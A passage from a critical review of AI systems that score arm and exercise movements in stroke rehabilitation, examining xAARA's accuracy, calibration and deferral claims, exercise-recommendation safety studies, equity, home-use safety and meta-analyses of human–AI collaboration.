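However, the 94.2% may leave out the most difficult tasks. The two therapists both scored 904 tasks and disagreed on 124 of them, which leaves 780, close to the 788 in the main result. The methodology paper explicitly limits its own accuracy figures to cases where clinicians agreed. If the 94.2% has the same limit, accuracy over all tasks would be lower. Counting a match with one particular therapist as correct, and assuming that the system matches that therapist on half of the disputed tasks, it would be about 88%:

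(780 × 0.942 + 124 × 0.5) / 904 ≈ 0.88

The reported kappa of 0.934 is also too high for an unweighted kappa. With four possible scores and 94.2% agreement, chance agreement is at least about 25%, which limits unweighted kappa to about 0.92. Ahmed and Rikakis probably used a weighted version. The kappa of 0.847 for the model with 87.4% accuracy likewise exceeds its limit of about 0.83. If the 0.615 they report for the single-clinician labels is unweighted, the rise from 0.615 to 0.847 overstates the benefit of better labels.

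The group's two 2026 papers also give different results. In the methodology paper, Ahmed and Rikakis report 90.8% for tasks and 93.1% for phases, which makes phases the easier judgment instead of the harder one. They also report almost identical percentages for the system's match with the original ratings and for the agreement of outside clinicians who reviewed its output, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The xAARA paper's reference list still contains notes about sources to fill in, so some of these conflicts may be drafting errors.

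### Why matching one of two therapists is a weak test

When two therapists gave different scores, Ahmed and Rikakis had no single reference score, so they counted how often the system matched at least one of the therapists. It did so on all 124 disputed tasks and on 99.2% of the 615 disputed phases. They argue that the system always gives an answer that an expert would defend.

A very poor system could also pass this test. A program that always answers 2 would match one therapist whenever either of them gives a 2. When the therapists disagree, choosing at random among the four scores would match one of them half the time. A system that always copied one therapist would score 100%, and a simple way of combining the models in the study came close to doing this. It matched at least one therapist on every disputed task, but it matched the first therapist on two tasks and the second on 122.

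The model that Ahmed and Rikakis prefer agreed with the therapists little better than chance. Its weighted kappa was 0.13 with the first therapist and 0.06 with the second. It matched the first on about 85 of the tasks and the second on about 39. Ahmed and Rikakis take this split as a sign that the model did not adopt one person's habits, but a random choice between the two therapists, weighted towards the first, would produce the same result.

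These results also come from the best single design, not from all 692 models together. The published formula for the full system gives every model it includes the same weight, much like the simple combination that followed the second therapist, so the full system might follow that therapist too. In a better test, other therapists would discuss the 124 recordings and agree on a score for each without seeing the system's answer. The researchers could then count how often the system's scores matched theirs.

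### How multiplying probabilities creates confidence

xAARA combines its models by a method called product of experts. For each possible score, it multiplies the probabilities from all the models, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

combined probability = product for this score / sum of the products for all scores

Suppose two models each give a 70% chance to a score of 2 and 30% to a score of 3. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each score gives 0.49 and 0.09, so the combined probability of a 2 is 0.49/0.58, or 84%. Combining them this way is reasonable if the models have independent evidence and the two scores were equally likely to begin with.

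If the second model is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence, so the correct probability is still 70%, but the formula gives 84%. With ten identical models, it gives more than 99.9%, even though the models are still wrong three times in ten.

The models in xAARA are not identical, but they assess the same performance and learn from the same therapists' ratings. If the patient's sleeve hides the wrist, many of them may make the same mistake, and multiplying their probabilities counts the repeated mistake as additional evidence.

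The system excludes models that spread their probability almost evenly, with an entropy of at least 95% of the maximum, but this removes very little. A model that gives 45% to one score and divides the rest equally among the other three is still included, and five models with that same output would produce a combined probability of 97% for that score.

### Low entropy is not calibration

Ahmed and Rikakis report that xAARA reduced predictive uncertainty by 96.1%, and they conclude that it "reliably knows when it knows". They measured uncertainty as a share of maximum entropy, and it fell from 0.599 for a model trained on one clinician's scores to 0.023 for the full system. In the abstract, they describe the baseline as conventional single-clinician scoring, but it is that model rather than a clinician.

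Entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not whether the scores are right, so it cannot show whether a model is calibrated. The ten copied models had almost no entropy but were wrong 30% of the time. To check calibration, the researchers would group the outputs by confidence and count how many were right in each group. Ahmed and Rikakis call their models calibrated but report neither this comparison nor a calibration error.

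Their figures do allow a rough check. An entropy of 0.023 is what the system would have if it put about 99.5% on one score every time, which implies one error in 200. The doubt could instead be concentrated in a few cases. It allows for the most errors if the system is certain about most cases and splits its probability evenly between two scores in the rest. An even split between two of four scores has an entropy of 0.5, so at most 4.6% of cases could be like this:

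0.023 / 0.5 = 0.046

xAARA's probabilities imply that it would be wrong on half of those cases, or 2.3% of all cases, but it was wrong on 5.8%. If the entropy and accuracy figures describe the same outputs, it made at least two and a half times as many errors as its probabilities imply, so it is overconfident on average.

An overconfident system might still choose the right cases for review, as in the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues. But a therapist who sees 99% confidence beside a score will probably not look for a mistake.

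### Which cases go back to a therapist

xAARA runs three checks before it reports an assessment. It first checks whether the task score, phase scores and movement faults fit together under rules that therapists helped write. A task score of 3 with a phase score of 0 would presumably fail the first check. It then checks whether the same combination appears in other patients, and finally whether there is enough evidence at every level. If an assessment fails, the system flags it for people to review rather than forcing it to fit the rules.

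If low confidence is the only problem, meaning no score has a probability of at least 50%, the system consults all its models and tries again. This step reduced failures of the first check by 66.9%. Ahmed and Rikakis count this as an improvement, but they don't report whether the revised scores were more accurate. If they were not, the step may have removed useful warnings. The third check had no effect in the study because every assessment passed it.

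The models produced 667 different combinations of scores and faults. Of these, 298 passed the first and third checks, 164 also passed the second, and 44 recurred widely enough to count as general patterns. Only 12 appeared in both halves of a further test. These figures count each combination once, whether it was common or occurred in a single patient.

In a separate audit, 79.4% of the combinations were clinically valid, 9.8% were plausible but unusual, and 10.8% were invalid and went to review. If the audit covered the same 667 combinations, about 530 were valid, and at least 230 of those failed the automatic checks. The checks may therefore send therapists many assessments that need no correction.

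The share of cases that the system deferred is unknown. Ahmed and Rikakis write that it sends "the ambiguous 14–18% of cases" to review, but these figures match the shares of tasks and phases on which the two therapists disagreed (13.7% and 18.1%). The system would not know about these disagreements when it scored a new patient. The 14–18% also can't be the cases where its final confidence was below 50%, because the average entropy is so low that at most 4.6% of cases could have been below that level.

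The study shows that xAARA can flag cases, but not that it flags the ones it gets wrong. As with Lee and Tok's confidence scores, judging that would require knowing how many errors the deferral caught at a given workload, which the study doesn't report. The system made about 46 errors on the 788 tasks. Sending a random tenth of the tasks to therapists would catch four or five of them, so a useful method would have to catch many more at the same workload.

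### Four outside clinicians review the scores

Four clinicians who had not helped develop xAARA each reviewed 100 of its assessments after an hour of training. They agreed with almost every score below 3:

| Score from xAARA | Agreement, lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 97.5–100% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 46.7–81.8% | 67.0% |

Since 3 is the highest possible score, a clinician who disagreed with it must have thought the patient deserved a lower one. On average, clinicians rejected one in three of the system's judgments that a movement was normal, even though xAARA was meant to clarify the line between normal and abnormal movement. The number of cases may be small, though, as three of the four percentages for a score of 3 would fit counts of 9 of 11, 7 of 15 and 8 of 11.

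Average agreement on the phases ranged from 86.8% for moving the object to 95.7% for the initial reach. For movement qualities, it ranged from 84.8% to 90.5%. All four clinicians' results for the release phase are identical in both sets of figures, so one set may be a copying error.

The four clinicians saw xAARA's assessment before giving their own view. This makes agreement easier, because a clinician who would have hesitated between a 1 and a 2 can accept either. Lee and Chew avoided this by having people score each video before seeing the AI's output. If the four clinicians had done the same, their scores would have been an independent test of xAARA.

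Ahmed and Rikakis could also have planted some wrong scores among the 100 to see how many the clinicians caught. Without this check, near-perfect agreement on lower scores could mean that the system was right or that the clinicians accepted its mistakes. No group scored the same patients without the tool, so the study cannot show whether using it made anyone's scores more accurate.

All four clinicians said the system fitted their practice well and they would be willing to adopt it. But reviewing a task took them 2.5 minutes on average, almost as long as the 2.7 minutes the original therapists took to rate one in full. At that rate, reviewing all 19 tasks would take nearly 48 minutes, while an ordinary ARAT takes 5 to 15. The extra detail may be worth the time for some patients, but the system would relieve the shortage of time that motivated the project only if therapists left most of the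 scores unchecked. That depends on the system reliably referring doubtful scores back to them.

### Review cues for squats

*PhaseAware* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also proposes sending doubtful cases to a therapist, but uses a much smaller model. The model scores squats in two public collections of exercise recordings, so the results do not transfer directly to arm tests after stroke. It divides the recording of each squat into equal thirds for descent, bottom and ascent. If someone goes down slowly and comes up quickly, it therefore counts part of the descent as the bottom.

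To suggest what a therapist should look at, the software hides one phase or body part at a time and measures how much the score changes. If hiding the trunk changes the score most, the software suggests looking at the trunk. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a place to look, not an explanation of what is wrong with the movement.

The xAARA paper reports that the model reduced error by 88.9%, but this compares it with an older published result that the researchers did not reproduce under the same conditions. Against the best alternative in their main comparison, the typical error fell by about 29%, from 0.0326 to 0.0230 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other collection, the model's error was almost the same as a simple neural network's (0.0973 against 0.0987). The researchers trained the model on 70% of the recordings and tested it on the rest, but they don't mention whether they kept all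 of each person's recordings in the same set.

The phases helped only moderately. Without them, the error rose from 0.0230 to 0.0301. It rose to 0.0480 when the researchers trained without artificially worsened examples, such as squats with added trunk compensation.

The model's errors were larger for poor and middling squats than for good ones, which supports checking those cases first. But no therapist has yet tested the cues, and Zheng and colleagues do not report what share of squats the model would flag or how many of its errors would be among them.

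### Models trained on other kinds of data

Rehabilitation teams rarely have enough labelled recordings, so some start from a model trained elsewhere. Mesquita, Cóias and colleagues (2025), in *Frame-Level Real-Time Assessment of Stroke Rehabilitation Exercises from Video-Level Labeled Data*, compared how well several of these models detected compensation. Two had learned to recognise human actions from body positions. A third, MOMENT, is a foundation model, meaning its developers trained it on large, varied data so that others could adapt it to many tasks. The data were measurements over time from many fields, with no focus on human movement.

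The researchers adapted and tested each model on 1,260 videos of 18 stroke patients doing five exercises, such as brushing their hair or putting on socks. Each test used a patient whose videos had been left out of the adaptation. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen video with compensation above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Average AUC |
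|---|---|
| LSTM, trained only on these patients | 58% |
| SkateFormer, trained first on human actions | 65% |
| Action Transformer, trained first on human actions | 68% |
| MOMENT, trained first on many kinds of measurement | 73% |

MOMENT was significantly better than the model trained only on these patients, but not significantly better than either model trained on human actions. Training on other data first seems to help, but the study doesn't show which kind is best. Results varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 20 points for MOMENT, so it was probably close to guessing for some of them, and a therapist would need to know which ones.

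The team also wanted to detect compensation at each moment, so that software could correct patients as they exercise. Labelling every frame by hand is slow, so they used the models to label the frames that had led to a judgment of compensation, and trained a second model on those labels. The best version reached an AUC of 72%, against 69% for a model trained on therapists' frame-by-frame labels. Mesquita and colleagues suggest that the automatic labels may be more reliable than human ones. But the difference was not significant, and they chose the cut-offs for the automatic labels by balancing two kinds of error, which seems to require the human labels.

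### General-purpose models that watch video

A vision-language model produces written answers to questions about images. A therapist could in principle give it a video and the FMA scoring rule without first training it on stroke patients. Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding*, using 899 videos of 28 people, some healthy and others with mild to severe impairment. The model gave nearly everyone the same total score. Its errors were about as large as those from scoring every item 1 without using the video.

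The models did better on coarser questions. One identified which of nine activities a person was doing in 53.4% of videos. This rose to 77.5% after the researchers changed the wording to match how the model described objects, for example from "comb" to "small rectangular object". But when only one hand was moving, a larger model wrongly reported movement in the other more than 60% of the time, which would be a serious mistake in a test that scores each arm separately.

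Li and colleagues used only models with freely downloadable weights, and tested only one on the FMA, without adjusting the questions to suit it. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result should not be taken as a limit on what current models can do. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (2026) and *X-AQA* (2026) continue the research on judging movement with such models, and *X-AQA* combines training from several kinds of activity.

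In one of the failures in Li's study, a severely impaired patient tried to raise an arm and barely moved, which earns a 0, but the model's output described movement that had not happened and reported success. Software could refer such a case to a therapist only if its confidence fell when it made this kind of mistake. Li and colleagues recorded only the model's most probable answer, so their results do not show whether its confidence fell.

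## From score to exercise: how errors could harm patients

A wrong score can harm a patient only through the treatment that follows it. Suppose a woman recovering from a stroke reaches for a glass by leaning her trunk, and the software scores the movement as normal. If her therapist accepts the score, he may have her practise with heavier objects or higher shelves, or end arm therapy because she seems to have recovered. Harder practice with the same lean could strain her shoulder or, if she is standing, make her fall. Ending therapy early could limit how well her elbow recovers. The opposite error, a normal movement scored as compensated, could keep her on exercises that are too easy.

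Researchers have measured the early steps of this path much better than the later ones:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software scores an abnormal movement as normal | Measured: for example, outside clinicians rejected about a third of xAARA's top scores |
| The therapist accepts the wrong score | Measured in experiments with videos |
| The wrong score changes the therapy | Inferred for patients, measured in one computer simulation |
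| The changed therapy causes pain, a fall or lost recovery | Inferred from related evidence |

*Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a review of 38 studies, found that mild problems such as muscle fatigue and local pain were most common when patients first wore a device or after their training became more intense. This supports the idea that advancing therapy too quickly can hurt patients, but the evidence is indirect because the problems did not involve wrong scores. Sauerzopf and colleagues' link between compensation and chronic pain is also indirect.

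Lost recovery is harder to detect than pain, because nobody knows how well the patient would have recovered with a correct score. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to therapy planned with or without the software and compare their recovery months later. Song and colleagues found that prospective studies of clinical impact are uncommon even for models that predict recovery after stroke.

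A therapist who treats the patient in person may notice the lean at the next session and correct the plan. The risk is probably greater when software also chooses the exercises or when the patient practises alone.

### 944 exercises judged on paper

In *Identifying the risk of exercises, recommended by an artificial intelligence for patients*, Griefahn, Zalpour and Luedtke (2024) examined whether an app chooses exercises that might harm people with musculoskeletal pain, such as neck or back pain. The app applies if-then rules, based on expert knowledge and clinical guidelines, to what patients enter about their pain, diagnoses and work. Because the app doesn't assess movement, the study can't show what a wrong movement score would do.

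The app's maker, which is also listed among the authors' affiliations, supplied the records of 80 users. Twenty physiotherapists with at least five years' experience read each record and judged the recommended exercises, about 12 per patient and 944 in all. They marked an exercise as a risk if it could increase that patient's pain or discomfort.

Griefahn and colleagues report that the physiotherapists considered 99.92% of the exercises safe. This is misleading. They counted only the 14 exercises that three physiotherapists flagged, and apparently divided by the 18,880 individual ratings instead of the 944 exercises. Dividing by 944 gives 1.5% flagged, not 0.08%. At least one physiotherapist flagged 26% of the exercises:

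| Physiotherapists who flagged the exercise | Exercises | Share of 944 | Expected if the flags fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 247 | 26.2% | 268 |
| At least two | 48 | 5.1% | 40 |
| At least three | 14 | 1.5% | 4 |
| Four | 3 | 0.3% | Fewer than 1 |

(The paper's text describes the 247 as exercises that only one physiotherapist flagged, which would bring the total to 312, or 33%. But another of its tables divides the 944 exercises into 247 risky and 697 not, so the counts are probably cumulative.)

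The last column shows how little the physiotherapists agreed on which exercises were risky. If the same number of flags had been assigned at random, almost as many exercises would have received two or more. Only the number with three or more flags, 14, is clearly higher than expected by chance, so a few exercises probably had a problem that several physiotherapists recognised.

Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.017, which is close to no agreement beyond chance. Griefahn and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading when one answer is rare, and prefer the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which was 0.634. That coefficient assumes that two people answering a yes-or-no question agree half the time by chance. But the average physiotherapist found a risky exercise for only 9.5% of patients, and two people who did so independently would agree on about 83% of patients:

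0.905² + 0.095² ≈ 0.83

A coefficient of 0.634 implies that the physiotherapists agreed about 82% of the time. They also differed greatly in how cautious they were. One found a risky exercise for 34 of the 80 patients, while the average was 7.6.

A flag from a single physiotherapist still carried some information. Patients rated each exercise after doing it, and for exercises meant to loosen muscles, the scale ran from 0 (painful) to 10 (not noticeable). On that scale, flagged exercises averaged 4.65 and the others 5.56 (p = 0.001). Mobility exercises showed no such difference, and the study included only 12 strength exercises. Most flagged exercises had only one flag, so counting only those with three would discard warnings that patients' ratings partly support.

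The physiotherapists judged the exercises on paper, without meeting the patients or seeing them move, so their judgments don't measure how often the exercises injured anyone. A safe exercise can become unsafe if someone does it badly or too often, and patients chose their own number of repetitions. A stretch can also hurt without doing damage, or feel fine and cause problems later. The panel did not judge exercises chosen by a physiotherapist, so we can't tell whether 26% is high. It also did not consider whether a safe exercise would help the patient.

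The ratings led to three new rules in the software and changes to several others, including blocks on some exercises for patients with certain kinds of pain.

### Choosing before seeing the system's choice

Ramírez-Cruz, Sucar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift*, compared what a physiotherapist said they would do next with the recommendation of a system that plans sessions of Gesture Therapy, a set of video games for practising arm movements after a stroke. A camera tracks a hand-held gripper while the patient plays. The games progress from simple reaching to rotating the arm, then to tasks that combine movement with grip, an order modelled on the FMA. After a session, the system can recommend keeping the same game, switching to another of the same type, or moving to a harder or easier type.

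The system learned to choose by training on simulated patients. It gained 50 points for an improving trend, lost 75 for a worsening one, and lost 150 for low success at high difficulty. The penalty for overloading a patient was therefore much larger than the reward for any improvement, which should make the system's choices cautious.

The simulation also shows how a wrong score could change therapy. When Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues changed only the patient's trend (improving, stable or worsening), the recommendation changed in 44 of 63 situations (70%). Changing only the rating of movement performance altered it in 17 (27%). Software that scored compensation as improvement could easily recommend a different exercise. This system might make that error because it tracks the hand-held gripper but not the trunk, so a patient who leaned forward would appear to reach farther.

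The physiotherapist reviewed 72 cases. Half were real sessions with three healthy adults, which the physiotherapist watched on video, and half were sets of generated values. In each case, the physiotherapist chose one of the four actions, then saw the system's choice and said whether they agreed. They agreed in 63 cases (87.5%).

This order reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, because a reviewer who has already chosen "stay" has to face the disagreement when the system recommends "move up". The clinicians who reviewed xAARA's scores did not have this safeguard. But Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues do not specify whether the 63 cases are matches with the physiotherapist's first choice or answers to the later question. If the latter, the physiotherapist could have switched to the system's recommendation after seeing it, and some anchoring may remain.

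If they are first choices, the agreement is far above chance. In the 36 real sessions, the system recommended moving up about 15 times, going back 10 times, staying 6 times and switching 5 times. Two people choosing independently in those proportions would agree about 30% of the time.

However, one reviewer's judgments cannot show how much other physiotherapists would agree, and the panel in Griefahn's study suggests that they might differ a lot. This reviewer had also helped set the priorities behind the system's points, so some of the agreement may show only that the system had learned this person's preferences, as Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge. The recommendations also depend on which version of the system is used, since versions trained from different random starting points recommended different actions in 18% of the possible situations.

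For patient safety, the nine disagreements matter more than the 63 agreements. It would be worrying if the system recommended advancing people whom the physiotherapist would have held back, but the paper does not report the direction of the disagreements. The study also used healthy volunteers, so it could not show how the system handles movement after a stroke. Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues warn that real patients may tire sooner and improve more slowly, so the system could advance them too quickly.

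They also point out that each decision moves a patient by at most one step. This limits the harm from a single error, but a system that misread the same lean after every session could move her up repeatedly.

### Patients for whom machine and clinician diverge

Errors may also affect some patients more than others. *Evaluating Equity in AI-Supported Functional Assessment* (2026) examined this in 90 adults at least six months after a stroke. According to *On Agreeing with AI*, a detailed critique of the study, the patients wore motion sensors while they reached, stood up from a chair and walked in front of a depth camera. Ninety-six physical and occupational therapists rated the same performances by eye. Agreement between machine and clinician (ICC) ranged from 0.68 for leg symmetry to 0.79 for speed.

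The machine's scores were on average 1.8 to 2.9 points higher than the clinicians', apparently on a scale from 0 to 100. If a score overestimates a patient's ability, therapy could advance too early. But the average gap is small compared with the smallest detectable change in one patient, which the researchers put at 10.7 to 13.6 points. They converted the sensor measurements to the clinicians' scale by matching the lowest and highest measurements to its ends, and another method could have given a different gap.

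The gap was wider for older patients and for those whose stroke was longer ago. The effect of severity is unclear. The paper reports smaller gaps for patients with greater impairment, but it defines higher scores on its severity measure as better function, which would reverse the finding.

*On Agreeing with AI* also identifies a problem with the analysis behind these results. The analysis appears to use 186 cases, the number of patients plus the number of therapists, but each case should be one therapist's assessment of one patient. The findings on age and time since stroke are worth checking in another study but are not yet reliable.

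Even if the difference were reliable, the study could not show whether the machine or the clinicians were wrong, because it had no independent measure of function. The machine may miss something in older patients, or clinicians may expect too little of them. The study also did not compare patients by ethnicity or income, although its title includes the word "equity".

Few studies allow those comparisons. *Artificial intelligence in rehabilitation* (Abdalla, El Arab and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 earlier reviews and found no systematic review that reported effects separately by sex, race or socioeconomic status. In *How equitable is digital rehabilitation for people after stroke*, fewer than 5% of 87 studies reported patients' education, social capital or socioeconomic status.

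### Who is missing from the training data

Small training samples make a system more likely to score some patients less accurately than others. *AI-Based Stroke Rehabilitation Domiciliary Assessment System with ST-GCN Attention* (Lim, Kim and Choi, 2025) describes a system that scores exercises at home, built using recordings of 11 stroke patients and six people without disabilities. The study admitted only patients who scored at least 30 on the FMA and at least 22 out of 30 on a cognitive test. The recordings therefore include no patients with the weakest arms or the most trouble with memory and attention. Patients with cognitive problems may also be the least able to notice a wrong score.

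Lim and colleagues divided 1,142 recorded movements into training, validation and test sets, but do not say whether they kept each patient's recordings in the same set. The system's errors on new patients may therefore be larger than reported. Abdalla and colleagues report that video-based systems are commonly less accurate with new people or new camera angles.

An average can hide such failures. If a system correctly assesses 95% of 90 mildly impaired patients but only 50% of 10 severely impaired ones, its overall accuracy is 90.5%. A clinic that saw only this figure would not know that the system was wrong for half of the severely impaired patients.

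### At home without a therapist

The best safety data on home rehabilitation come from telerehabilitation, in which therapists guide patients by video, phone or app. In *The Safety of Telerehabilitation*, Shnitzer, Chan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 randomised trials and counted 201 adverse events in 65,352 sessions, or 0.31 per 100. The rate was highest in stroke, at 0.61 per 100. At that rate, four patients training three times a week for three months would have about one event between them.

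Where trials reported severity, most adverse events were mild, and no trial attributed a serious event to telerehabilitation. The control groups, most of which received usual care or rehabilitation at a centre, had 0.46 events per 100 sessions. One fall may have been related to ReHub, an interactive exercise system. Yau, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with the delivery of telerehabilitation across rehabilitation populations*, found a similar overall rate, but the two reviews include many of the same trials.

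These results are reassuring about remote therapy, but much less so about software used without a therapist, because Shnitzer and colleagues excluded home programmes in which no therapist monitored or adjusted the exercises. Only 11 of the 37 trials they included reported whether adverse events were related to the treatment.

*Feasibility, acceptability, and functional outcomes of a home-based exergaming telerehabilitation program* reports no falls or worsening of pain among people who exercised at home with video games. But a trained caregiver attended every session, and the researchers excluded people at high risk of falling who had no suitable caregiver. Many patients who practise alone would not have met those conditions.

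Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues plan to have therapists approve the system's recommendations in early clinic sessions, then let it work more independently at home. By then it would have learned from the therapists' corrections, but nobody would be there to notice if the patient started compensating in a new way.

Abdalla and colleagues recommend that home systems log their failures automatically and pause unsupervised sessions when something concerning happens. A pause rule based only on the movement score would fail whenever the score was wrongly high. Asking patients about pain and fatigue would give the system a separate warning.

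### What incident reports can reveal

There appear to be no published incident reports specific to software that scores movement in rehabilitation. This is only weak evidence that the software is safe, because much of it is still in research and few patients have been treated based on its scores.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of device problems in its MAUDE database. Someone could search it for these products by manufacturer and name, as *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* did for AI devices in general. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well a system designed for all medical devices captures problems with AI.

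Reports on other AI devices show that harm occurs. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, in which 16% of the reports described harm and 4% described near misses. These figures do not give a rate of harm, because the reports do not show how often people used the devices without a problem. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that adverse events were reported for 5.2% of devices after they reached the market.

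Most of this experience comes from other fields. Of 903 AI devices on the FDA's list by August 2024, 692 were for radiology and 29 for neurology, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals.

Injuries from rehabilitation robots are better documented. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* reports about 17 adverse events per 100 people who trained in stationary walking robots, mostly involving skin, other soft tissue, muscles and joints. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* describes a review that found two cases of broken bones with wearable walking robots.

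Harm from a wrong score can be harder to recognize than a bruise from a robot. If the score leads to weeks of unsuitable exercise, the patient may develop shoulder pain that they and their therapist attribute to the stroke. To trace the pain back to the score, a clinic would need to keep the recording, the AI's score, the therapist's final score and the reason for each change in treatment.

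## Do people and AI together beat either alone? Pooled evidence from medicine

The largest of the stroke experiments analysed data from 27 people, too few to settle whether a therapist and an AI do better together than either does alone. Researchers have pooled studies of the same question across many other tasks, in medicine and outside it. On average, people working with an AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

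### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and the tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices.

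To put such different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score with AI − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). On the test just described, people with AI would score an average of 6.4 points higher than people alone, but 2.3 points lower than the better of people alone or AI alone.

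The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

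Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which is plausible but which they did not test. Part of the pattern could instead arise because people tend to stick to their own answers, which keeps them close to the baseline when they are the stronger party and far below it when they are the weaker one. But that would not explain why people gained when they were the stronger party. For the hotel reviews, the earlier arithmetic, assuming independent errors, implies that people would have had to be 2.2 times as likely to keep their own answer when it was right as when it was wrong just to match the AI.

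Movement scoring is a choice among fixed options, and on tasks of that kind people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, although that gain could be due to chance. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

These averages are poor forecasts for any particular tool, because 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better party reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. That comparison also slightly favours the better party, because the higher of two measured scores is sometimes higher by chance. This bias might explain a little of the overall loss, but it cannot explain the gain when people were stronger. The estimated benefit over people alone may be too high, because the researchers found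 signs that journals publish favourable results on that question more readily.

### The same pattern with generative AI

In October 2026 the same team released an analysis of generative AI only (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers, and they repeat the process as new studies appear. The October run included 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons and had almost no overlap with the earlier set.

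People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, but did worse than the better of people or AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20. Only 171 of the comparisons, or about one in eleven, came from experiments that tested the AI alone. The other experiments can show that a tool helps its users, but not whether people using the tool do better than the tool alone.

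Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in 2024. Experiments that gave people and the AI different parts of the task had better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses to test, because they examined many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that divided the task may have differed in other ways too. Dividing the task would be easy to try in rehabilitation. Therapists in the 2020 experiment noticed that the software was more reliable on range of motion than on compensation, so the software could score range of motion while therapists score compensation.

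To check the agents' work, the team had a second agent, built on another company's model, review only 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after full reading, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The analysis does not establish how working with an AI for a long time affects people's own skills.

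### Do people need to learn when to trust it?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reread all 74 papers. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

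| Condition | Comparisons | Difference from the better of person and AI (g) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 |

Only the loss with explanations but no feedback is clearly different from zero. The gain with both explanations and feedback is promising, but its interval includes zero, running from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason.

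Berger and colleagues' explanation is still sensible. Someone who sees an AI's reasons and then learns whether it was right can discover which reasons go with errors. Without that feedback, a fluent reason may just make the AI more persuasive. In three studies with detailed data, participants learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task gave them useful signals.

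The stroke experiments were also short, with 16 videos per person in the 2023 study of counterfactuals and 28 in the study of delegation. Therapists who used the software for months might do better, but time alone would not be enough, because a therapist who accepts a wrong ARAT score does not normally find out about the error.

### Clinicians working with language models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. They found ten peer-reviewed studies published by June 2025, and each pooled figure rests on only two or three of them:

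| Outcome | Studies | With a language model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined score for diagnosis and treatment decisions | 2 | 4.88 points higher | 0.65 to 9.12 points higher |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.2 minutes shorter to 5.0 longer |

The accuracy figure is almost useless, because clinicians could reach the top of its interval only if they were right no more than 3% of the time without AI. The gain in the combined score is statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues estimate that a new study could find anything from a 32-point drop to a 41-point gain. There is no sign that the models saved time.

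Clinicians wrote better records with a language model, but factual error rates remained high, at roughly 26–36%. These are errors in documents, not wrong diagnoses, and they have no direct equivalent in a score from 0 to 3. They would matter if software also drafted an assessment report, which could name the wrong arm or describe a movement the patient never made.

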